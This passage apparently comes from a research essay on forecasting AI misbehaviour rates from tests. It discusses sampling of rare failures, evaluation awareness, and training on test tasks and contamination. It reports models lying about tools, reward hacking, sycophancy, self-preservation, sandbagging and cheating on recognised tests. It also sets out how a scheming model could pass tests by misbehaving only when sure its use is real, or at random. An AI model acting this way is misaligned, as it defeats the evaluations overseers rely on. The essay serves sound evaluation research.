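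Scoring is also less consistent for behaviour. GSM8K has an answer key, whereas misbehaviour usually has to be scored by a judge. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), Petrova and Burden had three models score the same set of about 450 transcripts from 1 to 5. Claude Opus 4.5 gave an average of 4.06 and GPT-5.2 gave 3.43, although they largely agreed on which responses were better. A forecaster who switched judges between the forecast and the check would measure a large change even if the behaviour stayed the same. OpenAI avoided this by using the same grader for both.

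Benchmarks leave out some behaviours that matter in use. Vishwarupe and colleagues had coders review 16 well-known benchmarks and found none that scored whether an answer helps the user verify it. Researchers can't predict that behaviour from those scores, however careful they are with prompts and judges.

### Exchangeable cases

Suppose a developer could draw 1,000 of next month's conversations at random and found misbehaviour in 20. Every conversation had the same chance of being drawn, so the sample has no systematic reason to differ from the rest. The developer could calculate the best estimate for the rest, 2%, and its likely error without knowing anything about why the model misbehaves.

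A random sample of conversations can tell us about the rest because the cases are exchangeable, meaning that swapping the sampled conversations with the others wouldn't change the statistics. But before release, a developer has only past conversations, so a random sample of them supports conclusions about that past collection. Applying the result to next month also requires assuming that the date makes no difference.

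Thomas and colleagues give an example from an early competition to build programs that read handwriting. The training examples came from Census workers and the official test examples from high-school students. Programs that made under 1% errors on held-out Census writing did substantially worse on the students' writing. Yann LeCun later created the well-known MNIST dataset by putting writing from both groups in both the training and test sets. That made the test fairer, but a program that had to read a third group's writing would still face writers unlike those it was trained on.

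Small and large models answer the same questions on a fixed benchmark, so a forecaster predicting their scores doesn't need the test items to be exchangeable. The forecaster does need the new model to resemble the old ones, which a developer can arrange by training them all in the same way. Forecasting behaviour also requires the users to stay similar, which the developer controls much less.

However, score forecasters also have this problem when a score is meant to predict performance on new questions. Thomas and colleagues measured it with 12 collections of dated items, including patents, legal citations and software vulnerabilities. Predictions of a model's score for a given year from one earlier year got steadily less accurate as the gap between the years grew. Using only the latest year instead of the average of all past years cut the error from 3.1 percentage points to 2.0, and the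 best statistical method for extending trends reduced it only to 1.9.

The effect was larger on LiveCodeBench, which keeps adding new programming problems. Predicting a month's score from the previous month's score gave an average error of about 8 points, while predicting it from a score a year earlier gave an error of about 19. Some of this difference could come from models having seen the older problems during training. But when the researchers used only problems that appeared after each model's training data ended, relying on the latest month instead of all earlier months still reduced the error by 39%.

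A forecaster can't fix this with a standard correction for age, because the direction of the effect varies. Two versions of GPT-5.6 did worse on newer items in a test of scientific citations but better on them in a test on the news. Old data can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. On a test of sorting research papers by subject, the average of all past years favoured a Llama model in each of 11 years, although a Qwen model was best in 10 of them.

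In most of these collections, drift lowers the score by a point or two, which is tolerable for a benchmark. Drift can make a forecast of rare behaviour far less accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 10% of conversations about one unusual topic and in no others. If that topic makes up 0.1% of conversations, the model misbehaves in 10 per 100,000. If the topic grows to 0.3%, the rate triples to 30 per 100,000. An accuracy score averaged over the same conversations could move by at most 0.2 percentage points, because only 0.2% of the conversations have changed.

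The evidence from real use is mixed. Williams and colleagues forecast better from recent private conversations than from WildChat, as exchangeability would suggest, but the two collections also differ in their users and how often the model uses tools. Using an earlier model's conversations worsened the forecasts less than they expected, though only between fairly similar releases.

### Frequent outcomes

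Sampling error depends on how common the outcome is. If a model answers 70% of a 1,000-item test correctly, the standard error of that score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1000) ≈ 0.0145

or about 1.4 percentage points. The true figure will usually lie between 67% and 73%, which is close enough for most purposes.

Suppose a developer checks 1,000 random replies for some misbehaviour and finds none. If the true rate is p, the probability of finding none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. The developer can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below 0.3%. When no trial shows the misbehaviour, this 95% limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies how to certify multi-step agents, traces such limits to statistical work from 1934.

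A rate of 0.3% is 300 per 100,000, which is higher than most of the misbehaviour rates OpenAI measured. At GPT-5.4's actual rate of lying about tools, 206.8 per 100,000, a check of 1,000 replies would have had about a 13% chance of finding no cases. For calculator hacking, at 35.2 per 100,000, the chance would have been 70%.

A small failure rate per step can also make failure likely over an agent's whole task. An agent that completes 1,000 steps without a failure could still have a failure rate of 0.3% per step. At that rate, if a task takes 300 steps and the steps fail independently, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.997³⁰⁰, or about 59%.

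Measuring a rate takes far more data than noticing that the behaviour exists. For a rare behaviour, the relative standard error is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of cases found, so a developer who wants it to be 10% has to find about 100 cases:

| True rate | Replies needed to expect 100 cases |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 35.2 in 100,000 | 284,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 million |

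OpenAI has enough traffic for the first two rows, but few outside testers do. Even OpenAI would have to rely on an automated grader, because 284,000 replies are too many for people to read.

Rarity doesn't explain OpenAI's worst forecast, though. If calculator hacking had been as common in the simulation as in real use, a sample of 100,000 replies would have contained about 35 cases, and almost never as few as the two or so that OpenAI forecast. A larger sample would have reduced the sampling error without correcting the forecast.

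*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents one way to estimate rare behaviours with less data. A model's answers vary between attempts, so a prompt that gets a safe answer in testing may get an unsafe one in, say, 1 attempt in 5,000. The researchers estimate this probability for every prompt in a test set, then focus on the riskiest prompts. They measure how the risk rises between the top 1% and the top 0.1%, and extrapolate to the top 0.001%, the kind of prompt a developer would expect to meet once in 100,000.

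Of the forecasts for harmful requests that extrapolated from 900 test prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the sample sizes tested, 72% of forecasts for the single riskiest prompt were that close. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a normal test in which nothing goes wrong gives only the 3-in-*n* upper limit.

The method can work with rarer outcomes by relying more heavily on exchangeability. Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same source, and in their experiments both came from the same set of machine-written prompts. They acknowledge that real attackers may adapt to the model. They extrapolated by a factor of a thousand at most, while a popular service may handle billions of requests a day.

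*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates how often a model fails by first making the failure more common. The method compares the probabilities a model gives to words before and after safety training, and uses the difference to push the model towards failure. It counts failures where they are easier to find, then extrapolates back to the ordinary model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate measured directly. The method worked for rates down to about 1 in 100,000, using around 1,000 labelled responses and an easy scan that needed no labels. Direct counting can take hundreds of thousands of labelled responses. To use the method, a tester needs unusually good access, including to the model from before its safety training.

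This resembles the hints that van Adrichem and colleagues gave to small models. Score forecasting is also hard when successes are rare, and it improves when researchers make successes more common. The evidence on behaviour forecasting so far comes from prompts that researchers chose or generated, and nobody seems to have checked either of the newer methods against how often a released model fails in real use.

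### A predictor that moves the target

A forecaster also needs a quantity that is known beforehand and has a steady relationship with the outcome. For scores, training compute works well as long as the developer keeps the rest of the training the same. Undesirable behaviour would also be easy to forecast if it had such a relationship with compute, for example if models lied a little more with each tenfold increase.

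There is less reason to expect such a relationship for a tendency such as flattery. More compute makes a model better at predicting text, and most abilities improve with that, but whether the model flatters people depends a lot on what the developer rewards in later training. A forecast based on training compute would have missed the likely effect of the thumbs-up rewards on GPT-4o's flattery.

Comparisons of existing models mostly show no single trend in safety with scale. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews how safety properties change as models grow. Some improve, such as calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy), some get worse, and many are flat or mixed. The direction often depends on how researchers measure the property. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests agents under pressure to hit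 a performance target. In some families the larger model was more likely to break rules to reach the target, but in Alibaba's Qwen3.6 family the largest model was markedly safer than a smaller one.

A model's developer may predict its behaviour better than its capability does. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compares 41 models from 12 developers. Among models from the same developer, the correlation between capability and safety was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, averaging −0.14 for misalignment and +0.26 for resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). After adjustment for capability, the developer accounted for about 34% of the variation in the misalignment rankings and 57% in the jailbreak rankings. This may help explain why GPT-5.2's behaviour rates predicted GPT-5.4's so well, since two models from one company share many training decisions.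 But forecasts based on the developer fail when the company changes one of those decisions, which is when they would be most useful.

The best evidence that behaviour has a general predictor comes from Petrova and Burden. They tested 24 models on 904 invented scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as sycophancy, deception and power-seeking, and scored each response from 1 (the model shows the behaviour being tested for) to 5 (it handles the situation perfectly). Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on others. A single factor accounted for 60.2% of the variation and the next for only 7.8%. This pattern closely resembles that of the general capability factor.

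For the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation between that score and the behaviour factor was 0.72. Capability accounts for about 52% of the variation in the factor, and knowing the score would reduce the typical error in predicting a model's position on the factor by about 31%. The correlation is useful but much weaker than the relationship between compute and ability within a model family, where Ruan and colleagues' straight lines accounted for more than 90% of the variation. It also covers models from different developers. The Claude models and GPT-5.2 ranked highest and the Mistral models lowest, so the correlation may partly reflect which companies put the most work into both ability and safety.

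Self-preservation was the only one of the 37 behaviours that correlated negatively with the general factor (−0.113). Petrova and Burden interpret this to mean that better-behaved models are less inclined to preserve themselves. Under their scoring guide, however, a model gets a 5 for supporting human control, for example by agreeing that its kill switch should stay. The negative correlation therefore seems to mean that models with better behaviour overall did slightly worse on this test.

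I wouldn't conclude much from the correlation in either direction, because with 24 models, chance alone will often produce one anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that having fewer models than behaviours also makes the whole analysis less stable. I would conclude only that a model's general score didn't help predict self-preservation, which is one of the behaviours people would most like to forecast.

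Other studies disagree about how strong the link with capability is. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether agents choose dangerous tools when they could use safe ones, and finds a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of general quality. However, Petrova and Burden cite earlier work by Ren and colleagues in which many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. A test such as TruthfulQA partly measures knowledge, so more capable models may well do better on it. How well capability predicts "safety" seems to depend largely on what a test counts as safe. None of these studies used data on how often released models misbehave.

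### Checked forecasts

Thousands of past benchmark scores are public, so anyone can fit a new formula to them, see where it fails and try again. For behaviour forecasting, OpenAI has only 60 pairs of predicted and actual rates, and outsiders can't add to them because they don't have the conversations.

A behaviour rate is a single number, so a developer can publish it without publishing people's conversations, which there are good reasons to keep private. OpenAI has done this. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers put their predictions, and later the results, in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. They also encourage other developers to test how well public conversations predict their own models' behaviour, since WildChat came from ChatGPT users and may predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of others.

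A developer can also publish the assumptions behind a test. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should require this, with outside experts reviewing the reasons given. They discuss dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, but the assumptions they list would be relevant to behaviour too. These include that the testers have thought of every way the model could cause harm, that a model that fails the test task would also fail at the dangerous one, and that the testers have elicited the model's best performance. For forecasts of future models, they add the assumption that the forecasts are accurate, and they noted in 2024 that nobody had the track record to support it.

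Barnett and Thiergart would stop development when a company can't justify its assumptions. They think many of these assumptions can't be justified well at present, so a strict version of the rule would stop a great deal of development now. People who oppose that could still accept the disclosure part. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a milder form, a six-row table stating what the testers measured, which scaffolding and context they used, and which claims the evidence supports. "Not measured" is an acceptable answer. A reader could then see at once when a company had tested a bare model but made a claim about its product.

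A list of assumptions can be honest and still be wrong, whereas a published forecast can be checked. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, suggests "prediction evaluations", in which a regulator might do the following:

1. Take the tests a developer has already run and write new ones of the same general kind, with more varied inputs.
2. Describe the new tests to the developer without letting it run them.
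3. Ask the developer to predict whether the model will succeed at each one.
4. Run the tests and compare the results with the predictions.

If the developer did little better than chance, the regulator could ask for more testing, require closer monitoring or delay the release. The exercise would need many questions, because someone guessing on 20 yes-or-no questions would get 14 or more right about 6% of the time. Chan also suggests comparing the developer with people who know only basic facts, such as the model's size and training compute, so that the developer doesn't get credit for easy predictions.

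Chan acknowledges three weaknesses in the idea. It might be simpler to run more tests and skip the predictions. Everyone might turn out to be equally bad at predicting, in which case the score wouldn't help a regulator tell developers apart. And if the regulator punished underestimates of danger more than overestimates, developers would learn to exaggerate the danger. I'd add that a developer could get very good at predicting one set of tests from another and still be surprised by what happens in real use. Comparing forecasts with observed rates, as OpenAI did, avoids that problem, but it gives an answer only after the release.

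Checking forecasts against real use lets forecasters find their mistakes, though it doesn't by itself make behaviour more predictable. After doing this, OpenAI traced its largest errors to the simulated conditions and replaced the system it suspected of causing them. Without the observed rates, it would have had no reason to think its forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 was wrong.

### Which conditions have researchers tested by changing them?

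Researchers have measured the effect of three of the conditions by varying the scaffolding around a fixed model, the age of the test data and how often small models succeed. The most direct test for behaviour is OpenAI's replay of GPT-5.4's own conversations.

The case for the other two conditions is mostly an inference from the contrast between scores and behaviour. Researchers have measured scores across many series of models that differ only in scale, but the behaviour studies above compare finished models that differ in many ways. No one has compared similar groups of behaviour forecasters with and without access to past results. Both conditions probably matter, but it is hard to say how much of the difference in accuracy they explain.

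| Condition | Benchmark scores | Behaviour rates | Basis for thinking it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same measurement | Met if testers keep the prompt, scaffolding and scoring fixed | Often not met, because products and their instructions change | Tested by changing the scaffolding, and by replaying a model's own conversations |
| Exchangeable cases | Not needed for fixed items, and only roughly met for new ones | Roughly met between similar releases, and doubtful for a very different model | Tested by using older test data and older conversations |
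| Frequent outcomes | Usually met, except when models score near zero | Seldom met | Tested for scores by giving hints; tested for behaviour only on researchers' own prompts |
| A predictor that moves the target | Met by compute within one training recipe | Weakly met by capability, and better by the previous model's rate until training changes | Tested for scores by training models at different scales; inferred for behaviour |
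| Checked forecasts | Met, with thousands of public scores | Barely met, with one company's published comparisons | Inferred |

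## What happens when the model or its developer responds to the test?

A sixth condition for forecasting from tests is that running a test must not change what it measures. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, and a developer who knows what a test contains can train the model for it. Both can affect benchmark scores as well as behaviour rates, but they harm behaviour forecasts more.

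### What a model can do and what it would choose to do

In 2023 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, distinguished between capability tests and alignment tests. Capability tests measure whether a model could do something if it tried, such as copying itself to other computers, while alignment tests measure whether it would try.

Hubinger was worried about a model that has aims of its own and hides them until testing is over. Such a model needs to behave well only when it suspects a test, so watching it behave well proves little. Testers of capability have a partial answer, because they can train the model on the task before they test it. Each method relies on a different assumption:

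| Method | What would make the result misleading | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model as it is | The model behaves differently because it suspects a test | Both kinds of test, if the assumption holds |
| First reward the model for succeeding at the task | The model never tries the approach that works, so there is nothing to reward | Mainly capability |
| First train the model on examples very similar to the test items | The model manipulates how the training changes it | Capability |

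Hubinger thought models would find it very hard to manipulate their own training, so he would trust the last method until models were well beyond human ability. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* raises more ordinary problems. For example, a model might do better with its own non-human strategy than by imitating people's solutions, or it might need more examples than the testers have.

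Extra training doesn't solve the problem for alignment tests. If testers train a model to be honest and then find it honest, they still don't know how honest it was before the training. Hubinger hoped that researchers would eventually judge alignment by understanding how a model works internally, but said that nobody could yet measure that understanding reliably.

The distinction also explains why recognising a test usually matters less for a benchmark score. If a model is already trying to solve a mathematics problem, recognising that the problem comes from GSM8K doesn't give it the answer. But a model can write either a refusal or an answer to a dangerous request, so a suspicion about who is asking can change which one it writes. Recognising a test can still affect a benchmark score if the model underperforms on purpose or, as some models have done, uses that knowledge to cheat.

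### How often do models recognise tests?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers measure it by asking the model, searching its written reasoning, or examining its internal activity.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested in *EvalDetectBench* whether models can tell tests from real use. They showed 12 models records of 413 test tasks and 333 real conversations or coding sessions, each followed by up to five questions about where the record came from. Each record's score was the share of "test" answers. They calculated each model's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

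These figures are closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of what models detect unprompted. They also depend on which model wrote the real conversations. Every model rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most realistic, and differences between model families remained even after the researchers had up to nine of the last messages rewritten. This could matter for deployment simulation, which replaces only the final reply and leaves an older model's writing in the rest of the conversation. In OpenAI's study, however, GPT-5.2 labelled simulated and real conversations as tests about equally often.

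Some apparent evaluation awareness may be familiarity with exam formats. When *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) varied prompt format separately from context, the best open model's AUROC was only 0.622, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.644 to 0.491, no better than guessing. These models are weaker than most of those Li and colleagues tested, so the result may not apply to the newest models.

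The evidence from models' internal activity has a similar weakness. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared six open models' internal activity when the prompt told them they were talking to a real user and when it told them they were talking to an evaluator. They then scored other prompts along the direction of that difference. In every model, the score at the best-performing layer separated benchmark questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. But the two sets of prompts also differ in style, which the score may partly reflect.

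The same models rarely mentioned being in a test. At least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty benchmark contained no such mention, and the internal score barely predicted which responses contained one. Searching a model's reasoning for such mentions can therefore miss a distinction the model makes internally.

Some commercial models mention tests more often. *Where We Are on Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model had too often said it suspected it was being tested.

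Training can change these rates quickly. OLMo 3 and OLMo 3.1, open models from the Allen Institute for AI, differ mainly in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning, but the later model's responses mention a possible test about twice as often. *Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence Through Training of Olmo 3* tracks the change across saved checkpoints. Part of the habit probably came from imitating another model, DeepSeek-R1. OLMo's developers had trained it on DeepSeek-R1's responses, and 21% of those in a large sample of safety-related examples mentioned a possible test.

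### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

A model can recognise every test and still behave exactly as it does in real use. Suppose it recognises a share r of tests, misbehaves at rate q when it recognises one, and misbehaves at rate b otherwise. The test will then give

measured rate = (1 − r) × b + r × q

If the model never mistakes real use for a test, its rate of misbehaviour in real use is b. Suppose b is 10% and the model recognises 80% of tests (r = 80%). If recognition makes no difference, its rate of misbehaviour when it recognises a test, q, is also 10%, and the test gives the right answer. If the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, q is 0 and the measured rate is 2%, a fifth of the real rate. A forecaster therefore needs to know q as well as r.

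The formula also shows that a test is still representative if the model would be equally suspicious of the same request in real use. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. A model asked to do something extraordinary may suspect a test even in real use. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that the plausibility of the task affected awareness more than the realism of the scenario, so adding realistic details to an implausible task may not help much.

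Aranguri and Bloom, whose results the OLMo study summarises, found that about 3% to 6% of open models' responses on safety benchmarks mentioned a possible test, and that models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in these responses. If awareness of being tested affected only those responses, it would raise the overall refusal rate by at most about 1.1 points (0.06 × 18). The effect could be larger if awareness also changes responses that don't mention a test, or smaller because the prompts that look most like tests are often ones that models would refuse anyway.

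To find out whether awareness of being tested causes the difference, researchers have to change that awareness. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, did this by altering models' internal activity. Pushing Alibaba's QwQ towards awareness raised the share of harmful tasks it carried out from 36% to 56%. Pushing Qwen3, another Alibaba model, away from awareness raised its share from 20% to 42%. A model that suspects a test may behave well to pass, or may carry out a harmful request because it assumes that nobody will get hurt.

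Anthropic ran a similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, suppressing internal features associated with fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests much less and misbehave more. We would expect this if some of its good behaviour depended on recognising tests. But altering internal activity is imprecise. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) cites work in which unrelated alterations were as effective at suppressing awareness as those designed for it.

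Changing the text avoids that problem but gives mixed results. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how models' own values bias their answers, added a note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation. In one of its tasks, this greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites two experiments that added thoughts about being evaluated to a model's reasoning or removed them. Schoen and colleagues found that this changed how often the model acted covertly, while Knecht and colleagues found at most a small effect on open models' answers.

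Zhuang and Aranguri suggest that the effect depends on the purpose the model attributes to the test. They ran 55 harmful prompts 500 times each on Qwen3-32B. The model complied 57% of the time when its reasoning mentioned a test of its abilities, such as following instructions, but 25% of the time when it mentioned a test of its safety. They then inserted sentences of both kinds into reasoning that hadn't mentioned a test, and report that 10 of 11 sentences had the predicted effect. However, their results section reverses the direction of the effect, apparently by confusing refusal with compliance, so the exact figures need checking.

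A model that has stopped mentioning tests may still behave differently in them than in deployment. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a program uses) more often in tests than in real use. They then resampled one model's reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained, and it still used the hints more often in tests, by 7%. In a smaller model the remaining gap was 65%. The experiment shows that such a difference can persist without any detectable mention of a test, but not how common this is, because the researchers trained the difference into the models.

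Together, these experiments are good evidence that recognising a test can change behaviour, but they don't support a standard correction for this effect. Its size and direction vary between models, and a developer can use a few weeks of training to change how often a model notices tests. A correction measured on one release could easily be wrong for the next.

### Is recognising real use more dangerous?

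Some researchers think this work concentrates on the wrong kind of recognition. A model that misbehaves unless it notices a test will sometimes get caught, because even if it recognises 99% of tests, it will miss about 10 in every 1,000.

A more careful model could behave well by default and misbehave only when it is sure the situation is real. Suppose 1% of high-stakes situations contain evidence that testers can't fake. The model could pass every test without recognising any of them as tests, then misbehave in some of that 1%. Hubinger cites an example from Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher: the factors of an enormous number, which are easy to check but which nobody knows how to find. More realistic tests wouldn't stop this strategy unless they also stopped the model from being sure when its use is real.

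A model might be able to pass tests and still misbehave in deployment without recognising either. If it misbehaved at random once in 10,000 interactions, it would have about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 tests without misbehaving. In a service with a million interactions a day, it would misbehave about 100 times a day. The model would need a way to act at random without revealing the plan in its reasoning, which may be difficult.

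One reply is that a scheming model would base its behaviour on whether a particular action could backfire, rather than on whether it was in a test or in real use, because developers monitor real use and may retrain a model over what they find. Such a model might behave well in monitored real use and badly where it expected no records. A developer who checked separately for awareness of tests and awareness of real use could miss this and be overconfident about safety. Both sides largely agree on this point and disagree mainly about whether "deployment awareness" is a useful name for part of the problem.

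Another reply is that nobody has shown that recognising real use must be easier than imitating it. Most conversations contain nothing that is easier to check than to produce, as the factors of a number are. Replayed conversations also contain real details, although a model with access to live systems might be able to check whether its actions had any effect.

There is little direct evidence either way. In the discussion under Aranguri's *Logits as a New Monitor for Evaluation Awareness*, one participant points out that models usually don't say clearly that they believe they are in real use, which makes the belief hard to measure. None of the experiments above shows a released model following any of these strategies. The argument is still a good reason not to treat a low rate of test recognition as proof that test results will carry over to real use.

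### When developers train for the test

Developers can change a model's benchmark scores even if the model never detects that it is being tested. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studies developers who use their knowledge of a test's general form during training. A developer might add many question-and-answer examples, or choose training text by how much it improves benchmark scores. These practices aren't cheating, because they don't require training the model on the test items.

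The researchers divided 56 base models into those trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report such practices. They fitted

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is training compute, c is the point on the log-compute scale at which scores start to rise, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. This advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

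They then trained every model on the same extra data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on both benchmarks. As a check, they gave the extra training only to older models, which then outscored the versions without it by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' original advantage.

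Memorised test items probably don't explain the MMLU gap. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had almost no advantage when the researchers scored each possible answer separately. When they presented the same questions as multiple choice, the advantage rose to 11 or 12 points. On MMLU, scoring the answers separately removed most of the advantage. Newer models seem to have improved at answering multiple-choice questions without gaining much knowledge.

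Practice also lowered the amount of compute at which abilities seemed to emerge. Among the older models, MMLU scores began to rise at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP before practice and at 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 23 times less, after practice on 64,000 examples. A straight line against the logarithm of compute accounted for 63% of the variation in scores before practice and 95% after it. Using the Brier score instead of accuracy had not removed the jump. The effects of practice support Snell and colleagues' approach of fine-tuning small models to predict when larger ones will start to succeed, and suggest that part of the MMLU jump came from learning how to take the test.

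Practice for a benchmark also affects comparisons between developers. By Ruan and colleagues' formula, Qwen1.5 14B was equivalent on GSM8K to a Llama 2 model with nearly three times its compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the Qwen1.5, Llama 2 and Pythia families followed very similar trends after equal practice, so much of Qwen's apparent efficiency may have come from practice. The original comparison is still useful to someone who wants to use the model as it is, but it is a weaker guide to what the model could do after further training.

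### Leaked questions and close copies

Test items sometimes get into the training data. Developers usually look for training text that shares long runs of words with a test, but *BAITBENCH* (2026) points out that paraphrased items can get past this check. Information about the test can also leak without copying, when a developer repeatedly checks models against the same held-out items and keeps the changes that raise the score.

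*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) looked for close copies of benchmark problems in OLMo 3's training data, which is public. It searched 1% of the base model's text and all of the data from later training, and used a language model to judge whether similar-looking items were equivalent. It found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. The reinforcement-learning data also contained exact copies of 70% of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark on which OLMo's developers had reported a score.

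They then measured what such copies do. MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, had no equivalents in the data, so the researchers wrote some. They trained OLMo 3 on equivalents of half the items and tested it on both halves. They also tested it on True Detective, another set of mystery stories:

| Training | MuSR, half with copies | MuSR, other half | True Detective |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 66.0% | 28.3% |
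| Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| Rewritten equivalents | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |

The 66% is the untrained model's score on all of MuSR. The model improved by about 20 points even on MuSR questions it had seen no copies of, so holding back some questions from the same test wouldn't have revealed the problem. It did not improve significantly on the other mysteries.

The pattern had exceptions. Training on rewritten copies of ZebraLogic problems hardly raised scores on that test. Training on rewritten MBPP problems also raised HumanEval scores, from 55% to 67%, so one programming test can evidently teach a model something useful for another.

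*Soft Contamination* also tests a more realistic mixture, in which copies made up 5% of 10,000 training examples. Scores on MuSR items without copies still rose by 13 to 19 points. But the paper bases that 5% on how often MBPP problems appear in training data. Short, standard programs like these are probably much more common there than equivalents of long mystery stories, so the experiment may overstate the effect on a typical reasoning test.

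### Why a score can stay predictable as it becomes less informative

Training for a test can make scores on it easier to forecast. It made them much easier to forecast in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' results, because differences in this training had been hiding the effect of compute. If a developer trains every model in a series for the test in the same way, a curve fitted to the small models can still predict the large one's score. The prediction fails if the amount or effect of this training changes with model size, as happened when Meta added GSM8K problems to Llama 3's training.

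A correct forecast of a benchmark score can still mislead the people who use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that practice raises every model's MuSR score by 20 points but doesn't improve its ability to analyse witness statements. The forecast of the MuSR score could be perfect, but a police force that chose a model for its score would get no benefit from those 20 points.

A behaviour forecast has no such protection, because it predicts the rate in real use. If a developer trains a model until it passes every test for flattery, the next test result is easy to predict. But if the model has learned only to recognise those prompts, it will flatter users as often as before, and a forecast based on the test will be far too low. Giving every model the same practice before testing works well for comparing abilities, but it doesn't help here because, as Hubinger explained, it would change the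 behaviour that the forecaster wants to measure.

*Soft Contamination* recommends refreshing benchmarks continually and reporting each score alongside one from a related test. If a model improves on the benchmark but not on the related test, it has probably learned something narrow. Developers can do the same for behaviour by keeping some tests out of training and drawing new ones from recent conversations. This would expose training that worked only on familiar prompts, but a model that also recognised the new prompts as tests could still pass them and behave differently in real use.
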